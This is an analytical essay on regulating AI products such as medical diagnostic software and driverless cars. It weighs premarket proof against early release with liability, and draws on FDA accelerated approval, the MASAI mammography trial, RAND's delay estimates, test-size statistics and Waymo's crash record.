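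The worst delays came when a company resisted. In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, based on a trial of 463 women. The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, and its results came in 2019, three years late. Among women who received Makena, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo, and babies in the Makena group did no better (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

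The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). The company agreed but still defended the drug. The FDA ended the approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial reported. Makena's annual sales had peaked at $387 million in 2017 (Fierce Pharma, *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*), when the confirmatory trial was already overdue.

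This record fits the prediction that companies lose interest in evidence once they can sell, as does another of Tibau's findings. Drugs whose confirmatory trials were already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to win regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But companies can be late without acting in bad faith. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo. Effective drugs also tend to produce clear results sooner. Whatever the reason for a delay, patients may spend that time taking a drug that doesn't work.

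Congress tried to fix the problem in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency should be able to withdraw approval faster. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and lawyer then at Harvard Law School, told Craven that the new procedures were still lengthy and that the law still let the FDA accept weak evidence out of a wish to help patients.

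Requiring full proof before any use would also have taken years of life from some cancer patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what older Americans gained from 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients gained a total of 76,000 years of life, an average of roughly five months each. But three approvals produced 68 percent of the gain, more than half the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17 percent received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. The estimated total gain may also be somewhat high, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one that extended survival.

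The lesson for AI depends on what alternatives people have to the new product. Someone with advanced lung cancer and no good treatment may gain a lot from early access. A woman attending breast screening in Sweden already has two radiologists reading her images, so she loses less by waiting.

Unlike staged authorisation, accelerated approval doesn't limit how many patients receive a drug, and the drug stays on sale until somebody removes it. The record of accelerated approval is therefore stronger evidence against accepting more uncertainty at general release than against running a small pilot with an end date. The FDA is considering the first of these for generative AI devices.

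### What a strong trial looks like

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that medical AI can be tested about as rigorously as a drug. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine breast screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

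The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. They are a good test of screening because they include the tumours it missed, and they tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the results after two years of follow-up.

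| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The trial tested the program in use with radiologists and patients, so software that worked well only on stored images could not have produced these results.

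The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse for interval cancers, which meant ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more. They narrowly succeeded. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

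The trial also didn't establish that AI saves lives, because it didn't measure deaths. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Longer follow-up would help distinguish these cases. The trial doesn't show how much the same software would help in an American clinic either, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

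The software was already on sale when the MASAI trial began, so the trial was not premarket proof in the strict sense. The Swedish government, a cancer charity and Sweden's regional cancer centres funded it. Supporters of prior proof can fairly point out that when the law doesn't require a trial like this, somebody other than the seller may have to pay for it. Opponents can reply that researchers produced the evidence without such a requirement.

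### When the software changes before the trial ends

The most common objection to full proof is that software changes faster than trials can test it. Nearly five years passed between the first woman joining the MASAI trial and the publication of its interval cancer results. Strictly speaking, those results apply only to the version tested. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017), the law professor Nicholson Price warned that the FDA's traditional review would probably block more flexible and up-to-date algorithms. He wanted a lighter FDA review, with developers disclosing how their algorithms work so that hospitals and insurers could evaluate them in use.

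A defender of prior proof can answer that not every update needs a new five-year trial. A maker could prove the main claim once, then test each new version on stored mammograms from women whose later health is known, and show that it misses no more cancers than the old one. A predetermined change control plan could set the pass mark. If a maker changes the product so much that this comparison is no longer informative, it has in effect made a new product, and doctors don't know whether it works. This answer is convincing for mammography but less so for a chatbot, because a stored conversation doesn't show how the patient would have responded to a different reply.

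Measuring something that shows up sooner, such as the number of cancers found, would speed up trials but repeat the weakness of accelerated approval. Drugs approved that way shrank tumours, but patients often lived no longer.

Rare harms are a harder problem for this position. Tutt suggested that a self-driving car should have to show, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To meet that standard, a fleet would need to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. No company can do that on a test track, so it would have to put the cars into wide use to collect the evidence needed to approve them for wide use.

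Tutt and AI Now ask for evidence of benefit and of the more common harms before sale, with monitoring for the rest. Tutt acknowledged that premarket controls had not always been enough for drugs, and AI Now wants more active monitoring of AI than regulators do today. The agency Tutt proposes could also approve a system with restrictions, such as a driving program for highways only, which comes close to a first stage of deployment. Asking for this evidence before sale is reasonable for most diagnostic software. For driverless cars, where the worst harm is rare even among human drivers, supporters of prior proof have to settle for a lower standard of proof or accept public roads as part of the test.

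### Uses that no audit would justify

Some critics would refuse certain uses however thoroughly auditors checked them, partly because nobody, including the auditors, may know how to measure the benefit. AI Now argues that seriously demanding proof of benefit could threaten the existence of some kinds of AI product, because researchers lack methods to validate the makers' claims.

In *From Transparency to Justification*, a 2022 paper, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making high-risk AI unlawful by default until its developer justifies it. A refusal would be provisional, since a developer with good enough evidence and legitimate aims could still win permission.

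People refuse other uses of AI for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Suppose a program decided, without a doctor, when to end a patient's life support, and auditors confirmed that it predicted death more accurately than any physician. Many people would still reject it because they believe a person must make that decision and be accountable for it.

Lawmakers have already banned some uses of AI regardless of how well it performs in tests. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions in mental health care, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The EU's AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

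The Illinois ban could rest on either kind of reason. One is the worry that a chatbot will miss signs that someone is suicidal. Researchers could compare how often chatbots and human therapists miss these signs, and legislators should specify in the law what result would reopen the question. The other is the belief that a person in crisis is owed another human being's attention, which no trial could prove or disprove. This second reason is a stronger basis for a permanent ban, but it has to be weighed against the needs of people who can't find or afford a therapist.

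## The case for earlier use with liability afterwards

The Illinois ban on AI therapy protects people from bad chatbots, but it may leave some people with no help. Supporters of earlier use think lawmakers and regulators routinely overlook this second group. These supporters would let companies sell most systems without asking permission and make the companies pay for any harm that follows.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for this approach, which he calls "permissionless innovation", for over three decades. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which innovators need approval first, and in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he compares this to a child asking "mother, may I". According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete,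 near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. A driverless taxi could arguably pose such a threat, so his principle leaves room for some prior checks in safety-critical uses.

### Why supporters would rather not wait

Supporters of earlier use mainly argue that delay also kills people. If a new system would prevent deaths, people it would have saved die during each month of review.

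Supporters also think reviewers are biased towards delay. Congress can summon the FDA officials responsible for clearing a device that injures patients, but if the agency holds back a device that would have saved as many people, their families usually never learn that it existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he couldn't find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

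Regulators sometimes face pressure to approve products sooner. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency began accelerated approval four years later. Those activists knew who needed the drugs, but the people who will die in car crashes three years from now can't organise in the same way, because nobody knows who they are.

Critics also complain that fixed compliance costs favour large firms. An application that cost $2 million to prepare would take 20 percent of a year's revenue at a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.2 percent at a company with sales of $1 billion. In its comments on generative AI devices, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a framework that is either too strict or too lenient could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. So even this business lobby doesn't treat the lightest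 possible rules as the safest for industry.

Supporters expect courts and insurers to take over much of the work of premarket reviewers. A company that must compensate the people it injures has a reason to fix its product. If claims rise, its insurer can raise the premium or refuse coverage. A premarket reviewer has to judge the risk before ordinary use begins, while an insurer can revise the premium every year as it learns how the product performs in use.

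### How far US policy has moved this way

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI. It would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, set up regulatory sandboxes, and override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. As the privacy group EPIC points out in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, these recommendations change no law on their own. EPIC also objects that the framework promotes nearly unfettered use of AI.

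Most of this fits the case for earlier use, but one recommendation works against it. The White House wants to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) treats the boundary between the developer's responsibility and the third party's as a grey area. Suppose a driver illegally looks at a phone while driver-assistance software steers, and the software fails to stop for a pedestrian. The software's design may have encouraged the driver's inattention. Protecting the developer in such a case would weaken the liability that is supposed to replace prior approval.

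Members of Congress have proposed more demanding rules. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had discussed requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks and letting the government block unsafe models. That plan covers only the most advanced models, so it would not apply to most diagnostic software.

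In January 2026 the FDA eased its oversight of some clinical decision support software, which advises health professionals about patients. Since 2016 the law has exempted such software from device rules if, among other conditions, the professional can check its reasoning.

In 2022 the FDA said that a program giving one specific answer, instead of a list of options, counted as a device. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency's conditions went beyond the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency now says it will not enforce device requirements against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions. The National Law Review notes that the agency had defended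 a stricter reading only a year earlier, when it denied a petition on the subject.

If a program names one drug when another would also be appropriate, the exemption does not apply and the program is still a regulated device, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. But the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The developer will often be the first to judge whether another drug would be appropriate, and the agency may never see the product.

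Software outside the device definition is exempt from the FDA's postmarket rules as well as its premarket ones, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Lawsuits and hospitals' own checks therefore have to provide most of the oversight for these programs. The exemption may even help a developer in court, because its lawyers can argue that the doctor could review the recommendation and should have caught the mistake.

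The FDA has not taken this approach to AI in general. It refused Harrison.ai's request to exempt image-reading software. *AI as health care*, by Scott, Prebula and Kontos, describes the FDA as offering faster entry for low-risk tools while expecting makers of AI devices to monitor performance after release.

### RAND's estimate of what waiting costs

The best-known attempt to quantify the effect of delay is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report on automated cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American nonprofit research institute. It compares selling the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

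*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model that estimates how many people would die on US roads each year with and without automated cars. The user has to supply the assumptions, which the model doesn't predict. They include how much people drive, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly automated cars spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

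RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
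| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars in the first scenario become nearly perfect only five years before those in the second go on sale. Much of the 520,000-life difference therefore comes from starting to replace human drivers earlier.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios for the release of self-driving cars. Earlier release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all of them, and waiting never saved more in the long term. The number of lives lost by waiting ranged from almost none to more than half a million.

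These results support lowering the safety standard for release but not removing it. Every car in the comparison is at least 10 percent safer than a human driver on the day it goes on sale, and someone would have to establish that. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra said that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". The comparison doesn't cover a car whose maker wrongly believes it is 10 percent safer.

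The size of the estimate also depends on how cars learn. Waiting does little harm if cars can improve quickly without widespread use, but Kalra and Groves considered that implausible. Waymo has since reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, with a fleet that covers a tiny share of American miles. This suggests that Kalra and Groves underestimated how much a company can learn from limited use. However, Waymo learned partly on public roads, so its experience supports staged use more than it supports keeping cars off the road until they are nearly perfect.

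Kalra also worried that one crash by a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that halted the industry, leading to the greatest loss of life. She therefore thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits, but other companies kept operating. The model also leaves out hacking, which could make many cars dangerous at once. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles when the research came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the research.

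A national total can also hide a change in who dies. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Noah Goodall considers the harm caused by delay and replies that society might reject cars that reduced deaths overall but killed more cyclists. RAND's lives-saved figures don't address that objection.

### When early release pays

A smaller calculation shows how much the argument depends on withdrawing bad systems. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and an automated system could take over 5 percent of miles now or after a three-year delay. If those miles are as dangerous as the average, human drivers would cause

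40,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 6,000

deaths on them during the delay. A system that halves deaths would have saved 3,000 of those lives. One that is 20 percent worse than human drivers would have cost another 1,200.

Let *p* be the chance that the system is the worse one. Early release saves lives on average as long as

(1 − *p*) × 3,000 > *p* × 1,200,

which holds whenever *p* is below 3,000 / 4,200, or about 71 percent. A regulator could think the system was probably dangerous and still save lives on average by releasing it.

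If monitoring leads somebody to remove the worse system after six months, the loss is 200 lives instead of 1,200, and the threshold rises to 3,000 / 3,200, or about 94 percent. The table repeats the calculation for a good system that is only 10 percent safer than human drivers, RAND's lower bar.

| If the system is good, it prevents | If it is bad, it stays in use for | Lives saved if good | Lives lost if bad | Early release pays unless the chance of a bad system exceeds |
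|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of deaths | Three years | 3,000 | 1,200 | 71% |
| Half of deaths | Six months | 3,000 | 200 | 94% |
| One death in ten | Three years | 600 | 1,200 | 33% |
| One death in ten | Six months | 600 | 200 | 75% |

Monitoring matters most when the likely benefit is small. Without monitoring, a car that may be slightly safer than human drivers is worth releasing early only if the chance that it is actually worse is below one in three. With monitoring, early release is worthwhile even if the car is more likely than not to be worse. People who favour early release therefore need good monitoring almost as much as people who favour staged use.

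Whether six months is realistic depends on the size of the fleet. If the fleet drove 5 percent of all miles, the worse system would cause about 1,200 deaths in that time, compared with about 1,000 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. For a fleet a hundredth of that size, the figures would be 12 and 10, and deaths alone could not show that the system was worse. Investigators would have to rely on more common events, such as injuries and near misses.

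Real driverless fleets are much closer to the smaller case. Even Waymo's 500,000 rides a week are well under 0.1 percent of American driving. Holding such a fleet back for a year would directly cause few extra deaths. Most would come later, if the delay postponed the growth and learning that RAND modelled.

### Whether lawsuits can do the reviewer's job

Lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance software show that courts can award large damages but may take years to do so. In April 2019, a Model S with Autopilot engaged ran a red light and a stop sign in Florida at about 62 miles per hour while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, leaving the company facing about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according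 to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

A verdict of that size gives carmakers a reason to be careful. But it came more than six years after the crash, and the case was still on appeal in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, partly because they thought such large awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida senator had also proposed a law to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, though the bill stalled in March. Liability rules may become more lenient between a product's release and the time its victims reach court.

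Most cases produce less public information than a full trial would. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in California at about 70 miles per hour, killing its driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. His family's lawsuit claimed that Tesla had misled drivers about what the software could do. A judge found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and let that claim go ahead. Tesla then settled confidentially (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Lambert describes a pattern in which Tesla settles fatal cases shortly before trial. Settlements pay families sooner and spare them a trial, but other drivers don't get to see the evidence.

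A regulator can find patterns of failure that a single lawsuit rarely reveals, but only if it has access to data from many crashes. In 2023, a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving software hit and killed Johna Story, 71, in blinding sun glare while she was directing traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla settled her daughter's lawsuit on undisclosed terms. NHTSA kept investigating, and in Tesla's records it found other crashes in poor visibility where the software failed to notice the problem or warned the driver too late.

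Proving the cause of an injury is often harder in medicine. Imagine that a program reads 10 million scans a year at 1,000 hospitals and misses one more cancer per 10,000 scans than radiologists would. That adds 1,000 missed cancers a year, but only about one per hospital. Radiologists miss cancers too, so the hospital has no reason to suspect the software. A patient would struggle to prove that a radiologist would have found that particular tumour. The company might never face a claim, even though comparing records from all the hospitals would show the problem.

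Liability also deters a company much less when it can't pay for the harm it causes. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes $20 million of harm or $200 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making insurance compulsory, and they can also make it easier for victims to collect. In Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer of an automated car to pay people injured while the car was driving itself, without their having to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

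However, an insurer can't price a new system sensibly without evidence. It would probably ask for test results, limit cover to a few cities at first, and require crash data before extending it. These are private versions of premarket evaluation, staged authorisation and postmarket monitoring. An insurer might do them faster than a government agency, but it has a financial reason to care only about harms that lead to claims, so the cancers in the example above would barely affect the premium.

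In the United States, strict approval already replaces some liability for medical devices. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval protects a device maker from many claims under state law. Most AI devices are instead cleared through the 510(k) route, which generally does not give this protection, so injured patients can still sue the manufacturers. A company might therefore accept a more demanding review in exchange for protection in court, but patients would then depend more on the FDA making the right decision.

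Liability is most promising for driverless taxis. After a crash, the victim usually knows which company's car was involved, no human driver shares the blame, and a company as rich as Alphabet can pay. Liability is least promising for software that advises a doctor, because the patient may not know about the software and the developer can blame the doctor. The programs the FDA stopped regulating in January 2026 are of this kind.

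## How much testing before deployment can show

An insurer, regulator or hospital assessing a new system would ask for test results. How much those results can prove depends mainly on how rare the feared harm is. A short formula gives the minimum test size needed to support a given claim.

### The size of a convincing test

Suppose a system causes harm in a share *p* of its uses, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of a harmless use is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* harmless uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester with a clean record wants to claim, with confidence *C*, that the true rate is below *p*. The record supports the claim if a system that really did cause harm at rate *p* would have had a chance of at most 1 − *C* of producing it:

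(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the smallest sufficient test is

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*.

To show with 95 percent confidence that its software seriously harms fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, a maker needs about 30,000 cases in a row without such a harm. This figure is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the rate of 1 in 10,000. If one harm occurs, the maker needs about 47,000 cases in total.

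In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to automated cars. The recent US rate was 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Requiring a record with no deaths is also unfair to a safe fleet, because even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have about a 78 percent chance of at least one death over 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive if some failures occur. The last column below applies their formulas to the medical example.

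| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Road deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported road injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Medical harm (1 in 10,000 uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 30,000 uses |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 960,000 uses |
| The system is 20% better than this (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 1.2 million uses |

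Showing that a system is somewhat better than current practice takes about 40 times as many test cases as showing, with no failures, that its failure rate is below a fixed limit. The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening enrolled over 100,000 women and still couldn't establish whether AI reduced interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

The answer also depends on whether the cars have to match the average driver or a sober one, which is not a statistical question. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* gives a US death rate of 1.35 per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the failure-free requirement to about 222 million miles. It also cites an estimate by Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, so matching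 them would take about 600 million failure-free miles.

### Two results from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, described this problem in aircraft software long before driverless cars. By the formula above, showing that software meets aviation's benchmark of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000.

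Butler and Finelli also examined possible shortcuts, such as having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, three moderately reliable programs could make one highly reliable system. But experiments had found that programmers working separately often made mistakes on the same inputs, and proving independence at the required level would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

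Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what somebody should believe after watching a program run for *t* hours without failing. If the observer began with no view about the failure rate, the chance that the program survives another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After a test with no failures, the chance that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only a 50% chance of another thousand, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million hours without a failure.

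Claims that go beyond what testing can show need other evidence, such as how the makers designed the system and what they did to prevent faults. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this point against Kalra and Paddock. It argues that nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to the confidence people already had. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on the starting confidence. Two regulators who start with different levels of confidence could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same clean record is enough.

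### What Waymo's miles have settled

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive hundreds of millions of miles before releasing a car to the public. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, but it was already running a taxi service while they did so. Regardless of who was at fault, the table compares Waymo's crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance.

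| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% fewer | Yes |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer | Yes |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer | Yes |
| Crash that injured a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | Yes |
| Head-on crash in which an airbag deployed | 9 | 13 | Fewer | No |
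| Fatal crash | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Unknown | No |

Waymo's researchers calculated crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for the places where its cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles are in the human-driven group, but a robotaxi crash usually involves only one Waymo car. Dividing human crashes by human miles would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is.

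The researchers raised the human rate for crashes with any injury because, by a federal estimate, police never hear about 32 percent of them. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the reduction in these crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 percent, though the conclusion would still hold. The researchers made no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. They couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

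Figures for individual cities need more care. Waymo lists 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes on average over that distance, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none by chance.

Waymo acknowledges that it is still unsettled whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that the cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated from these figures a higher death rate than the American average of one per 80 million miles.

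Two deaths are too few to support that comparison. The 95 percent range around Waymo's rate runs from about a seventh of the American average to more than four times that average. The units also differ, because the national figure counts each death once against the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated that it would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers. Waymo has since grown so quickly that it has already driven nearly the distance he expected to take 20 years, though not without deaths. Zipper reports that Koopman later estimated a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles. Waymo (2026) put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, and it drove about 50 million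 more in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in eight to nine years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

### What independent researchers make of the record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

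IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But its results for all reportable crashes varied by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's advantage seems to be larger in crashes that hurt people than in minor ones. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

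Some of the apparent safety benefit of robotaxis comes from empty cars, because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared 167 driverless crashes with crashes by human drivers, using federal data. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When the robotaxi was carrying a passenger, the driverless figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

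Having no one in the car affects how often a crash injures someone, but doesn't show how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is as large as the reduction in injuries. Empty cars therefore probably account for only a small part of the overall result.

Waymo's cars are also newer than average, and newer cars tend to be safer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this. In that study, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

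Other critics would compare robotaxis with professional drivers. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. They later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

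The result was fragile anyway, because it rested on three Waymo crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one in which an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla hit the line of cars at 98 miles per hour. The question is still a good one, but Waymo knows of no public data on professional drivers that would answer it.

Koopman's objection about software updates is harder to answer. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, but the formula only holds if *p* stays the same throughout the test. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few to analyse, and that it tests each release separately. Both are right, because the long record shows that Waymo's way of developing and checking software has worked so far, which is good evidence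 about the next version, although none of those miles tested that version.

### Why a good score may not carry over in medicine

The formula also assumes that test cases resemble real ones. Epic Systems' sepsis model is a well-known example of what happens when they don't. Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, sold them the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

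In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alarms in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those stays involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

Timing explains part of the weakness. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Doctors' orders for tests and drugs appear in the records, so a model can score well by picking up what they already suspect. Such a model would look accurate in a test on old records but give doctors almost no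 warning.

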